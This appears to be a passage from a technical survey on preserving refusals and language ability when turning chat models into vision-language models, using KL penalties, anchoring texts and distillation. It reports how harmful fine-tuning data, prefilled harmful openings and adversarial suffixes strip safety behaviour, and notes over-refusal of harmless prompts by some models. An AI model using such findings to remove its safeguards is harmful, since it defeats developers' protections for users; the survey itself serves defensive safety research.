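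The practical damage in Khanbayov and Kurban's distillation runs was modest, and adding a cross-entropy term on the same data reduced it about fourfold. The cross-entropy term in anchoring gives less protection, because it is computed on the image answers and not on the anchoring texts.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes the option of combining the dropped tokens into one. This takes little compute and keeps most of the signal. Rescaling only the reference, as *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) does for distillation, also moves probability back into the kept set, but it moves too much. The new model would learn to be more certain of its refusals than the reference was, which could increase over-refusal. With a few hundred tokens kept, the error would usually be small.

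Khanbayov and Kurban also describe an exact alternative, which is to store the reference's final hidden state and multiply it by the reference's output matrix to recover every logit. For Qwen3-8B, the hidden state takes 8,192 bytes per position. A trainer who runs the reference live in each step can use its full probabilities directly, without storing anything.

### When the VLM has extra tokens

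The KL formula compares the probabilities that two models assign to each token, so their vocabularies have to match. For this reason, Piskorz and colleagues took every teacher and student from the same model family. A LLaVA-style VLM normally keeps its text model's vocabulary, because images enter as vectors and not as vocabulary tokens. But some developers add tokens to mark where an image begins and ends, or to let the model generate images.

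Suppose that after a text prompt, the VLM gives new image tokens a total probability of 0.10, while the reference gives them zero. The VLM divides the remaining 0.90 among the text tokens in the same proportions as the reference. Forward KL stays finite because tokens with zero reference probability drop out of the sum. The loss is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, which discourages image tokens in a text answer. Reverse KL is infinite because it divides by zero. A trainer using reverse KL could remove the new tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities, but the penalty would then no longer discourage image tokens.

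Janus-Pro avoids the problem because it has separate output layers for text and for its 16,384 image tokens. Colasurdo and colleagues compute a separate KL term for each layer. None of these fixes is enough if the two models tokenize text differently, because the per-token penalty is then undefined.

### Which model to stay close to

The reference so far has been the original chat model. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor better-rated answers, also has a KL term, but its reference is usually a different model.

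Preference training by reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward minus β times the reverse KL from the reference. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, shows that the best possible model under this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to

reference(y) · exp( reward(y) / β ).

The reference model acts as a prior, and the reward shifts it. When all answers to a prompt get the same reward, the optimal policy is the reference model.

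Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. For each pair, the loss as *AlphaPO* (2025) writes it is

−log σ( β log( new(preferred) / ref(preferred) ) − β log( new(rejected) / ref(rejected) ) ),

where σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss contains only ratios to the reference, so it measures change since the reference and nothing before it.

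For a VLM, that reference is normally the model after vision-language training. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the typical choice is the fine-tuned model that preference training starts from. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) traced one widely used code path and found that it defaults to a frozen copy of the starting model when the user specifies no reference.

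In the worked example, the VLM that is now the reference gives the refusal 0.30 and "Sure" 0.60. If the preference data imply no reward difference for this request, the optimum leaves those probabilities unchanged, and the KL term penalizes any move back to 0.90. Restoring the original balance means raising the odds of refusing over "Sure" from 0.5 to 18, a factor of 36. With β = 0.1, this requires a reward advantage for refusing of 0.1 · log 36, or about 0.36. The data can provide this advantage only if they include harmful requests or the model generalizes from similar examples. If the original chat model were the reference, no reward advantage would be needed.

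Since the original chat model cannot process images, a trainer can use the VLM as the reference in the DPO loss for prompts with images, and the original chat model as the reference in a separate KL term for text prompts. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives DPO losses with several references. These losses would suit prompts that all the reference models can process.

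A KL penalty also cannot preserve a skill that the reference model lacks. Before the anime training, Colasurdo and colleagues' adapter had learned Welsh, reducing perplexity on Welsh text from 40.7 to 9.56. Their reference was the base model, which barely knew the language. The penalty preserved general English, but Welsh perplexity rose to 168.8, which was far better than the 4,634 without a penalty but still much worse than the base model. Likewise, a developer who gives a VLM safety training on images and then fine-tunes it further would need to use the checkpoint from after the safety training as the reference, because the original chat model lacks the new refusals.

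### Preference training that repaired language ability

Preference training can also repair earlier drift, which is surprising if it preserves that drift. In *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, Li, Lin and Pei (2024) started from LLaVA-1.5-13B, which follows text instructions less well than Vicuna. They took about 5,000 questions about images and had LLaVA write four answers to each. Google's Gemini rated every answer for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The highest-rated answer became the preferred one, and the rejected one had to score at least two points lower. They then trained LLaVA with DPO and LoRA at β = 0.1, using the original LLaVA as the reference and computing its probabilities in advance.

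| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 6.57 | 81.4 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5.99 | 79.3 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA, ordinary fine-tuning | 5.01 | 50.2 | 65.4 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned on its own best answers | 6.22 | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA, DPO | 6.73 | 86.4 | 66.8 |

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use GPT-4 to judge answers to text instructions. Although every training prompt included an image, DPO raised LLaVA's scores above Vicuna's on both, with little loss on the visual benchmark MMBench. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers that LLaVA had not written lowered the text scores.

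The KL term cannot have caused this repair, because its reference was the damaged model. The improvement must have come from the preferences or from some other effect of training on the model's own answers. The result also surpassed Vicuna, so DPO was training a new preference for answers that a judge likes more than it was recovering the original model. A KL penalty to Vicuna would have pulled the model toward Vicuna's own behavior.

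It is unclear how much the preferences contributed. Li, Lin and Pei reversed the labels on a random share of the pairs to check that the ratings were informative. Scores fell as the share rose. But with half of the labels reversed, which leaves no consistent preference to learn, the model still scored 6.26 on MT-Bench, above LLaVA's 5.99. They ran each benchmark once, and MT-Bench has only 160 scored answers, so this difference could be noise. They did not try a different reference model.

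Li, Lin and Pei tested instruction-following and visual ability but not refusals. Their prompts came from a dataset about scientific graphs and another meant to reduce false claims about what an image shows, so the preference data did not directly train the model to refuse harmful requests. On such requests, the KL term would pull the model toward LLaVA's weakened refusals rather than Vicuna's.

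## Choosing the prompts, tokens and strength of the penalty

A KL penalty reliably preserves a model's behavior only on the kinds of text used to compute it. The choice of those texts matters at least as much as the penalty's strength, λ, because a strong penalty on encyclopedia articles may do little to preserve refusals. The clearest evidence for this concerns language ability in a multimodal model, while the evidence on refusals comes from text-only training and tests.

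### Single training runs

Colasurdo and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Janus-Pro-7B on five targets that the base model handled poorly: poetry, Welsh, medical abstracts, an anime drawing style and black-and-white line sketches. This choice was sensible because a model that already handles its training data well barely changes, so finding no forgetting would mean little. After each run, they tested abilities they had not trained, using MMLU, two benchmarks of image understanding and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

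In these runs the penalty applied only to the type of output being trained, so an anime run had a KL term on image tokens but not on text. The team varied λ from 0 to 1.5.

| | Base model | λ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anime run: distance from the real style | about 0.24 | 0.155 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.205 | 0.221 |
| Anime run: perplexity on English | 13.71 | 13.67 | 13.68 | 13.78 | 13.76 | 13.76 |
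| Poetry run: perplexity on poetry | 32.7 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 25.9 | 26.7 |
| Poetry run: perplexity on English | 13.71 | 12.61 | 12.50 | 12.51 | 12.75 | 12.93 |

Lower is better in every row. The model learned the anime style best with λ between 0.25 and 0.5. At λ = 1 and above, the penalty held the image outputs so close to the base model that most of the style disappeared. Poetry got gradually worse as λ rose.

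The penalty made almost no difference to the untrained abilities, which stayed at the base model's level even at λ = 0. Replacing KL with other penalties, including L2-SP, did not clearly change this. The largest drop came from the line sketches, where one image-understanding score fell from 1785 to 1713, but a single run is not enough to be sure of such a small change.

### Chained runs

Those results alone would suggest that anchoring is unnecessary. Colasurdo and colleagues then trained one adapter on three targets in sequence, with a KL penalty of λ = 0.5 on whichever output they were training. The table shows the sequence that began with Welsh, including a variant of the anime run that adds a second KL term on Wikipedia text at λ = 1.

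| After training on | Perplexity, Welsh | Perplexity, English | Distance from anime style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 40.7 | 13.71 | about 0.24 |
| Welsh | 9.56 | 12.16 | 0.237 |
| Welsh, then anime | 4,634 | 229.8 | 0.132 |
| Welsh, then anime with the text penalty | 168.8 | 13.53 | 0.134 |

Image training was harmless when it started from the base model, but the same training ruined the text outputs of a model that had just learned Welsh. When the model had learned medicine first instead, English perplexity rose from 11.87 to 1,950. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth made the damage to Welsh about seven times smaller, but the model then learned much less of the style.

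The text penalty protected English without weakening the anime style, but it could not protect Welsh, which its reference barely knew.

The two tables also show that the right value of λ depends on which outputs are penalized. At λ = 1, a penalty on the image outputs removed most of the style, while a penalty on the text outputs had no drawback. The penalty can be much stronger on text prompts, where the developer wants no change, than on outputs that the training is meant to change, where it directly opposes the training.

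After the anime run, the model continued English text with nothing but whitespace. Its MMLU score fell only from 47.7% to 47.2%, because the test compared the probabilities of fixed answers and did not require the model to write anything. An anchoring experiment should therefore always include a test in which the model writes answers.

This is good evidence about where to apply a penalty, but it is narrow. It comes from one model, and the team repeated only the middle run of each chain with a second initialization. The anchoring and test passages came from the same collection of Wikipedia articles, so the result does not show that the penalty would have protected mathematics or dialogue. None of the tests measured safety. Janus-Pro also has separate output layers for text and images, whereas a LLaVA-style VLM uses the same output layer for answers about images as for all its other output.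 The two objectives may conflict more in a LLaVA-style VLM, and a text penalty may reduce its visual skill more.

### A penalty on harmful prompts

The trainer can protect refusals by computing the penalty on harmful requests. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with text-only data, using forward KL from the aligned model on 100 harmful prompts with safe answers. It defends against customers who slip harmful examples into fine-tuning data, so 5% to 25% of its 1,000 training examples were harmful.

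At each step, SafeGrad also computes separate gradients for the customer's task and the KL penalty. If their dot product is negative, it removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the penalty gradient. For example, if the task gradient is (3, −1) and the penalty gradient is (0, 1), the dot product is −1, so the task gradient becomes (3, 0). The trainer then adds the penalty gradient, multiplied by a strength ρ that plays the role of λ.

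After ordinary fine-tuning on a sentiment task, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of harmful prompts, averaged over the five proportions of harmful data. With SafeGrad, the average was 4.0%, and task accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

SafeGrad's gradient step probably matters less for vision-language training, where nearly all the data is harmless. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict. It was 0.02 with no harmful data and −0.16 with only harmful data. Without conflict, SafeGrad reduces to the ordinary KL penalty. Guo and colleagues found that low-conflict examples broke safety about as much as high-conflict ones, which suggests that removing conflict is not enough. Yi and colleagues varied the penalty in their ablations but kept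 the gradient step, so their results do not show how well the KL penalty works alone.

Mixing 100 refusals into the training set is much simpler than SafeGrad and worked as well when harmful data was rare. With 5% harmful data, it left 3.1% of answers unsafe, compared with 3.3% for SafeGrad. With 25% harmful data, it left 37.5% unsafe, compared with 4.2% for SafeGrad. The mixture is worth including as a baseline.

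KL works better than cross-entropy when there are few prompts, because it trains the model to keep its original probabilities rather than to fit a small set of examples. With ten prompts, SafeGrad left 4.6% of answers unsafe, while a version that trained on the refusals with cross-entropy left 31.5%. Going from 20 to 200 prompts didn't improve the KL results. Colasurdo and colleagues also found that a small set caused problems when they alternated image training with language modeling on ordinary text. With 320 passages, English perplexity rose to about 50, while 7,672 passages caused no harm.

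Twenty prompts is still too optimistic as general advice, because Yi and colleagues drew their alignment and test prompts from versions of the same dataset, BeaverTails. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) combines a KL penalty on harmless data with constraints on refusals. The constraints did not generalize with the smaller safety dataset it used first, so it switched to the full BeaverTails set of 330,000 prompt-answer pairs in 14 categories of harm.

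### Why the first tokens matter most

Safety training changes the beginning of an answer far more than the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the KL divergence between chat models and their base models at each position of a harmful answer and found it much higher over the first few tokens than later.

The first few tokens of a reply largely determine the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but forcing it to start with a short refusal phrase cut this to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Text that starts with a refusal normally continues as one, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening. But when Qi and colleagues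 supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model completed it 42.1% of the time.

Fine-tuning can undo refusals by changing a few token probabilities. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and token probabilities changed most at the start of the response.

Qi and colleagues' remedy multiplies the training gradient at each position by

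2σ( −β · log( new(token) / ref(token) ) ),

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and falls as training makes the target token more likely than it was under the reference. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a target token is ten times as likely as under the reference, its gradient has 2% of the usual weight at the third position and 89% at the twentieth.

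After fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 3.2% with the method and 23.4% with ordinary training, while summary quality fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. On grade-school mathematics, the method had less room to improve safety because the attack success rate was only 3.3% with ordinary training. The method lowered it to 2.0%, and accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LookAhead Tuning*, could not reproduce the benefit on summaries, although they used the same chat model, summarization dataset and source of harmful prompts. In their test, 69.7% of answers were safe with the constraint and 69.1% without it. The training settings may explain the difference from the earlier result, which would mean the method is not robust to them.

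LookAhead Tuning protects the same tokens by changing the data. It adds a stock opening such as "Let's solve this problem" to each training answer and tells the model in the prompt that the answer will start this way, so the model has little to learn about how to begin. With this change, 96.7% of answers to harmful prompts were safe. The models that stayed safer also drifted less on the first four tokens.

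Safety behavior may be less concentrated in the first few tokens in newer models. The training method in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) has the model reason about safety before it answers, and on harmful prompts the KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout the output. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the request, and the divergence peaks near the decision that follows. For such models, a penalty on only the first five tokens would miss much of the behavior it should preserve. A developer with access to the base model can check this in advance by plotting the KL divergence between the chat model and the base model at each token position.

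### A penalty on refusal words

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, limit the penalty to particular vocabulary tokens instead of positions. Their method, PACT, first compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on safe answers to harmful questions. The 50 tokens whose average probability increased most become the "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also a comma and "or".

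These tokens influence refusals. Adding 5 to their logits in the base model cut its ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same change to random tokens resulted in an ASR of 35.0%.

During fine-tuning, PACT adds a forward KL penalty over the 50 tokens at every answer position in the training data. In the main tests, a tenth of that data was harmful. The team built the method up in stages on a news classification task.

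| Penalty | Task accuracy (%) | ASR, StrongREJECT (%) | ASR, HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 83.7 | 95.0 |
| KL on the whole vocabulary | 89.3 | 36.7 | 73.0 |
| KL on the 50 safety tokens | 88.5 | 25.9 | 69.0 |
| … with more weight on the strongest tokens | 89.2 | 18.9 | 51.5 |
| … with a reference that partly ignores the prompt | 88.7 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| … with this correction fading later in the answer | 89.1 | 5.8 | 13.5 |

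Restricting the vocabulary helped, but less than the paper's title suggests. *SafeSteer* (2026), which restricts a reverse KL loss in a similar way, argues that a penalty on the whole vocabulary harms general ability. Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures show no such harm.

The largest gain came from changing the reference model's input. In a harmful training example, the reference predicts each token after seeing a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues' experiments show that a chat model given such a beginning often continues the harmful answer, so a KL penalty would preserve the wrong behavior. PACT mixes in predictions the reference makes from the answer without the prompt. A trainer who writes separate anchoring texts can more simply pair each harmful request with the chat model's own refusal.

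PACT also does more than keep the new model close to the reference. It weights the reference's probabilities but not the new model's, so the penalty is not lowest when the two models agree. With PACT, Llama-3.1-8B ended with an attack success rate of 0% on HarmBench, below the original model's 9.5%. The model may have become safer, or it may just refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Wang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

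SafeGrad and PACT both achieved their large gains in tests with harmful training data, so those results are little evidence of how they perform on harmless data. When Wang and colleagues removed the harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised the HarmBench ASR only from 7% to 8%, so there was almost no increase to prevent.

*Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) tested the harmless case more directly. It penalized squared changes in the logit of a single word, such as "I" or "cannot", while fine-tuning on general instructions. Ordinary LoRA at rank 32 raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 31.7%, but with the penalty on "I" the rate was 0%. At rank 16, the rate was 23.7% without the penalty and 2.9% with it.

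This is the best evidence that a penalty can protect more than it covers, since refusals survived even though the penalty was never applied to a harmful prompt. But the penalty did act on a word that begins most refusals, and general instructions resemble harmful requests much more than questions about pictures do, so it would be risky to rely on the same transfer in a VLM.

### The missing multimodal test

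All of these safety results come from text-only training and tests, including those for Gemma-3-4B, which can also take images. No published experiment appears to have added a KL penalty on harmful text prompts to LLaVA-style training and then measured refusals. Liu, Wang and colleagues say they did not explore multimodal models, and Colasurdo and colleagues used a multimodal model but ran no safety tests.

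Some indirect evidence suggests that text anchors may help with images too. Li and colleagues switched off the neurons that matter for refusing harmful text in ten VLMs. Only this intervention consistently reduced refusals across all their image conditions, while switching off neurons tied to visual harm had no systematic effect. Text and image refusals therefore seem to share much of the same mechanism. But these VLMs were already trained, and preserving the mechanism does not guarantee that a harmful picture will activate it.

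### Choosing the anchoring texts

A KL penalty trains the model to copy whatever the original chat model does, so the anchoring set should include only prompts that the original handles well. The developer should generate the original model's answers to every candidate prompt, remove the bad answers and use the rest as the anchoring texts.

| Prompts | Include | Remove |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Many kinds of harm, each in several wordings | Requests that the chat model fulfills |
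| Borderline | Harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones | Requests that the chat model refuses |
| Ordinary | Instructions, mathematics, code, conversation, every language that matters | Tasks that the chat model does badly |

*Safety Mirage* (2025) found that VLMs with extra safety training could fail when only the first word of a question changed, apparently because they had learned to associate certain words with refusal. The prompts should therefore cover each kind of harm with a question, a command and a request for a story, and harmless prompts should use the same openings.

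General safety examples can cover specialized subjects fairly well. *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on telecommunications questions, and harmful answers to telecom-specific requests rose from 2.3% to 28%. Mixing in 2,500 general safety examples lowered the rate to 5.5% without reducing task accuracy. That is still more than twice the original rate, so the prompts for a specialized VLM should include some harmful ones from its field.

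For the borderline set, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) suggests pairs of prompts that share a topic and differ only in what the user wants. It trains the model to refuse the harmful prompt in each pair and can use forward KL to a frozen reference on the harmless one. In an anchoring set, the KL penalty can apply to both prompts. Llama-2-Chat is a difficult reference because it refused two thirds of the harmless prompts in Lee and colleagues' tests. Removing the harmless prompts it refuses avoids reinforcing those refusals directly, though training on the harmful prompts may still preserve some of them.

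A few hundred prompts of each kind seems a reasonable start, since SafeGrad needed fewer and *Every Sample Counts* needed far more. The developer should also set aside an entire safety benchmark from another source, with no overlapping prompts, to test whether the protection generalizes.

### Sweeping λ

Published values of λ are poor guides because each team averages its penalty differently. PACT worked best with λ at 3, and values above 5 interfered with the task. SafeGrad gained little from raising λ beyond 10. Averaging matters especially for refusals. In the earlier example, a KL of 0.70 at the first token became 0.0035 when averaged over a 200-token answer. Cutting the harmful anchors to their first ten tokens raises the average to 0.07, which has the same effect on those tokens as making λ 20 times larger. For a model whose safety extends further into the answer, the cut should come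 later.

A practical sweep could go as follows.

1. Train without a penalty and record visual accuracy, ASR, over-refusal and text scores. Repeat with another seed to see how much the scores vary by chance.
2. Give the harmful prompts one λ and the borderline and ordinary prompts another, so that long ordinary answers do not drown out short refusals.
3. With the learning rate fixed, train at λ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 for both sets. Then vary each λ separately around the best value.
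4. Discard any setting whose visual accuracy falls below an acceptable level chosen in advance. Among the rest, choose the smallest λ after which ASR stops improving, provided over-refusal has not risen.
5. Repeat the chosen setting with a second seed and test it on the benchmark set aside earlier.

Recording KL on both the anchoring prompts and some unseen harmful prompts during each run also helps. In their DataShield experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that KL on harmful prompts stayed small after fine-tuning on data with a low risk to safety, so it is a reasonable early signal. If KL is high on both sets, the penalty is too weak. If it is low on the anchoring prompts but high on the unseen ones, the developer should add more varied prompts, because raising λ will mostly reduce visual skill.

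## Distilling a text teacher that cannot see the image

The KL penalties described so far compare the VLM with the original chat model on text. A penalty on image questions would cover more of what a VLM does, but the chat model can't see the images. If asked "What color is the bus?", it can only guess from how often each color appears in text, or reply that it has no picture to look at.

Copying those guesses would damage the VLM. Say the bus is blue, and the chat model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.5 and "blue" 0.1. If the trainer weights forward KL by α and the cross-entropy on the correct answer by 1 − α, the loss is lowest when

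new model(y) = α · reference(y) + (1 − α) · correct(y),

where correct(y) is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. At α = 0.5, the best VLM under this loss gives "blue" 0.55 and "yellow" 0.25. At α = 0.7, it gives them 0.37 and 0.35, so it is almost as likely to name the wrong color as the right one, however clear the picture is.

Researchers have tried three ways to distill from a text teacher that cannot see the image: using text-only prompts, letting the teacher use the VLM's internal representation of the image, and giving the teacher a written description of the image. The multimodal evidence for all three mostly concerns language ability and reasoning. The safety results come from text and speech models.

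### Leaving images out of the distillation

The simplest approach is to distill only on text-only prompts, as the text penalties in the previous two sections do. What a VLM learns this way can carry over to images. *VOLD* (Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid, 2025) taught the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B to reason without using any images, with the text-only Qwen3-8B as the teacher. It first fine-tuned the VLM on reasoning the teacher generated, then combined reinforcement learning with distillation. The VLM improved on four visual reasoning benchmarks, and by more than with reinforcement learning alone.

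The initial fine-tuning was essential. Without it, the two models wrote so differently that the teacher's probabilities gave the VLM little useful guidance. This mismatch should be less of a problem with anchoring, because the VLM starts with its teacher's weights.

VOLD measured reasoning but not safety. Refusals may carry over less well than mathematical reasoning, which is much the same whether the problem is given as text or as a diagram.

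### Letting the teacher use the student's view of the image

*LINGUDISTILL* (Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the text teacher access to the image through the VLM itself. The method relies on attention, which language models use to combine information from different tokens. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, converts the matches into weights, and uses them to average the values. The stored keys and values therefore contain all the image information available to later tokens.

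One training step of LinguDistill works as follows.

1. The student, which is the VLM, processes the image and text. Each of its layers stores keys and values.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the text model from which the VLM was built, processes the same sequence and computes its own queries.
3. In every layer, the teacher compares its queries with the student's keys and averages the student's values. It uses its own weights for everything else.
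4. The teacher's output layer produces probabilities for each token of the answer.
5. The trainer computes the loss and updates only the student.

The loss at each answer position is

α · T² · KL( teacher || student ) + (1 − α) · CE,

where T is the temperature, applied to both models in the KL term. This is forward KL. The weight α depends on which dataset the example comes from. It is positive for eight datasets that rely on reasoning and knowledge, and zero for nine that require reading documents, charts or text in pictures. Irawan and colleagues call this selective distillation. After training, the developer discards the teacher, so the finished VLM is no larger or slower than before.

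Key-value sharing needs no extra modules, but the two models must have the same architecture. It also makes the teacher a less stable reference, because the teacher's keys and values come from the student. The teacher's weights stay fixed, but its probabilities can drift along with the student's during training. A KL of zero would then no longer mean that the VLM behaves like the original text model.

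According to the paper, the student should learn representations that the frozen teacher can interpret. However, the pseudocode stops gradients at the teacher's output, so the student isn't directly trained to do this. The method probably depends on the student's keys staying similar to those the teacher would have computed. None of the reported variants removes the sharing, so it is unclear how much the teacher gains from the image.

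### What selective distillation preserved

Irawan and colleagues tested the method on nanoVLM, a 460-million-parameter VLM, with the 360-million-parameter chat model SmolLM2 as the teacher. They trained each variant for 4,000 steps on fewer than 600,000 examples from the 17 datasets, or on only the eight language-heavy ones. The text-only score averages three multiple-choice benchmarks of science and common sense. The language-heavy score adds three benchmarks with images.

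| Variant | Text only | Language-heavy | Documents and OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting VLM | 0.444 | 0.527 | 0.629 |
| Plain fine-tuning, 17 datasets | 0.382 | 0.471 | 0.592 |
| Plain fine-tuning, 8 datasets | 0.384 | 0.481 | 0.587 |
| Uniform distillation, 17 datasets | 0.388 | 0.524 | 0.461 |
| Uniform distillation, 8 datasets | 0.424 | 0.540 | 0.512 |
| Selective distillation, 17 datasets | 0.444 | 0.564 | 0.557 |

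All of these scores measure ability, not safety. Plain fine-tuning lowered the text-only score by 14%, and leaving out the document datasets didn't help. Uniform distillation, which applies the teacher to every dataset, barely improved on that and seriously harmed document reading. Selective distillation kept the text-only score at its starting level and harmed document reading less.

The poor result for uniform distillation suggests that key-value sharing doesn't fully solve the problem of a teacher that can't see the image. If the teacher could use the image as well as the student does, its probabilities on document questions should not have been so harmful. Switching the teacher off for those questions made the method work.

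Selective distillation also used different values of α and T from uniform distillation, but this probably doesn't explain the improvement. A selective variant with α = 0.3 and T = 2 had the same average scores on text and documents as the main version, to within a thousandth. (The paper lists α = 0.7 and T = 4 for both the main version and a supposedly stronger one, so the exact main setting is uncertain.)

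Every run started from the finished VLM, which already scored 0.444, so selective distillation prevented a further loss of language ability. Irawan and colleagues describe this as recovering lost ability, but the runs don't show whether the method can restore what the VLM lost when its developers first built it from SmolLM2. The comparison includes no score for SmolLM2, so the size of that earlier loss is also unknown.

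Plain fine-tuning was also a weak baseline. It made the VLM worse or no better on nearly every benchmark, including the document ones, so a developer would have done better to keep the starting model. The experiment therefore can't show how much the method reduces gains in visual skill when there is something useful to learn. Irawan and colleagues ran each variant once, on one small model family, and did not test refusals.

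*Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024) tested the full LLaVA recipe at the 160-million-parameter scale, where ordinary training cut scores on three language datasets by 40% to 64%. Softened targets, which leave some probability on tokens other than the correct one, nearly always reduced this drop by much more than LoRA did. Part of the benefit of distillation may therefore come from soft targets in general and not from the particular teacher.

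### Reading PEAEC as "peace"

Selective distillation reduced accuracy most on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. The distilled VLM answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, compared with 726 after plain fine-tuning. It still got 133 of the 150 questions on recognizing printed words right, compared with 137. Half of the loss came from questions that require finding one field of a receipt or form, where correct answers fell from 147 to 84 out of 200.

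Irawan and colleagues examined 172 questions that only the VLM trained with ordinary fine-tuning answered correctly. Given an image of the meaningless string PEAEC, the distilled VLM wrote "peace". Asked for the date on a receipt, it gave the store's opening hours. It also rounded 5.04 to 5 and replaced job titles with similar ones.

A language model learns which text is likely, and "peace" is far more likely than "PEAEC". Distillation strengthens this bias toward likely text, which helps when the image is ambiguous and the text is ordinary, but hurts when the task is to copy an unusual string exactly. These errors occurred even though the trainer had switched the teacher off for all document datasets, so the teacher's influence spread from the other eight datasets.

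The same weakness could distort results on a safety test such as FigStep, because a VLM that misreads the instruction in the picture may give a harmless answer without refusing. Anyone testing this method on FigStep should also check whether the VLM can transcribe the pictures.

### Giving the teacher a description

A written description of the image supplies the missing evidence in a form any text model can process. In *H-OPD*, Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a VLM describe each image in light of the question, then gave a text-only teacher the question and the description. A second teacher, also a VLM, received the image itself. At each token, the method gave more weight to the teacher whose probabilities were more concentrated on a few tokens.

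With Qwen3-VL-2B as the student, the average over 11 multimodal benchmarks rose from 48.1 to 51.1 with a VLM teacher alone and to 53.5 with both teachers. The OCRBench score did not fall. Perhaps the VLM teacher was more confident when the answer required reading, and so took precedence there. But a text teacher can also be very confident in a word that isn't in the picture. Yin and colleagues aimed to improve reasoning and did not measure safety or text-only ability.

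H-OPD uses the text teacher's probabilities. A trainer can instead have the teacher write an answer from the description, then train the VLM to produce that answer from the image with ordinary cross-entropy. The two approaches are closely related. If the teacher samples its answers at temperature 1, the average loss is

E[ −log new model(answer) ] = KL( teacher || new model ) + H(teacher),

where H(teacher) is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which training can't change. Minimizing cross-entropy on the teacher's answers therefore minimizes forward KL, with samples in place of full probabilities. Each sample carries less information, but the trainer doesn't need to keep the teacher in memory, and the two models don't even need the same vocabulary.

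This also explains why a model's own answers should cause less forgetting than answers from another source. If the VLM got the same information from the image as the text model gets from the description, the two models would assign the same probability to each answer, and the average gradient would be zero. The VLM has to learn how to get that information from the image. Answers written by GPT-4 also train it to write like GPT-4, which may overwrite behavior unrelated to images.

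### Safety after training on rewritten answers

The direct evidence that this protects refusals comes from text-only training. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat each instruction and answer in a dataset and asked it to write its own response using that answer as a guide. For mathematics, they kept the original answer if the new response didn't reach the right result. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on the resulting answers.

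The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got a safe answer, with and without a suffix designed to defeat refusals. Before training, the shares were 99.8% without the suffix and 88.9% with it.

| Training data | Plain requests: original answers | Plain requests: rewritten | With suffix: original answers | With suffix: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.1 | 87.1 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
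| Alpaca (instructions) | 86.5 | 96.2 | 52.7 | 86.2 |
| LIMA (instructions) | 81.4 | 94.4 | 58.1 | 78.1 |
| OpenHermes (instructions) | 91.5 | 96.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 |

Rewriting prevented most of the loss on the instruction datasets, although the method adds no safety examples. It helped less on mathematics, but it didn't hurt learning there. Accuracy on GSM8K was 34.4% with the rewritten answers and 31.9% with the originals.

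Yang and colleagues judged safety by searching the responses to a single set of requests for refusal phrases, and did not test whether the model refused harmless requests too often. It did not refuse everything, though. On ordinary instructions, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a baseline model's 66.0% of the time before training, 66.7% after training on rewritten mathematics answers, and 23.4% after training on the original answers.

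A later method, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026), keeps the dataset's answer and adds it to the teacher's prompt but not the student's. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token of that answer, using forward KL. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 66.0 on five general benchmarks before it was trained to call software tools, 64.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 64.8 after training with this method. This is a modest improvement in retention, and the experiments did not cover safety. The teacher is also a running average of the student, so it gradually moves away from the original model. A frozen teacher would be better for keeping the student close to that model.

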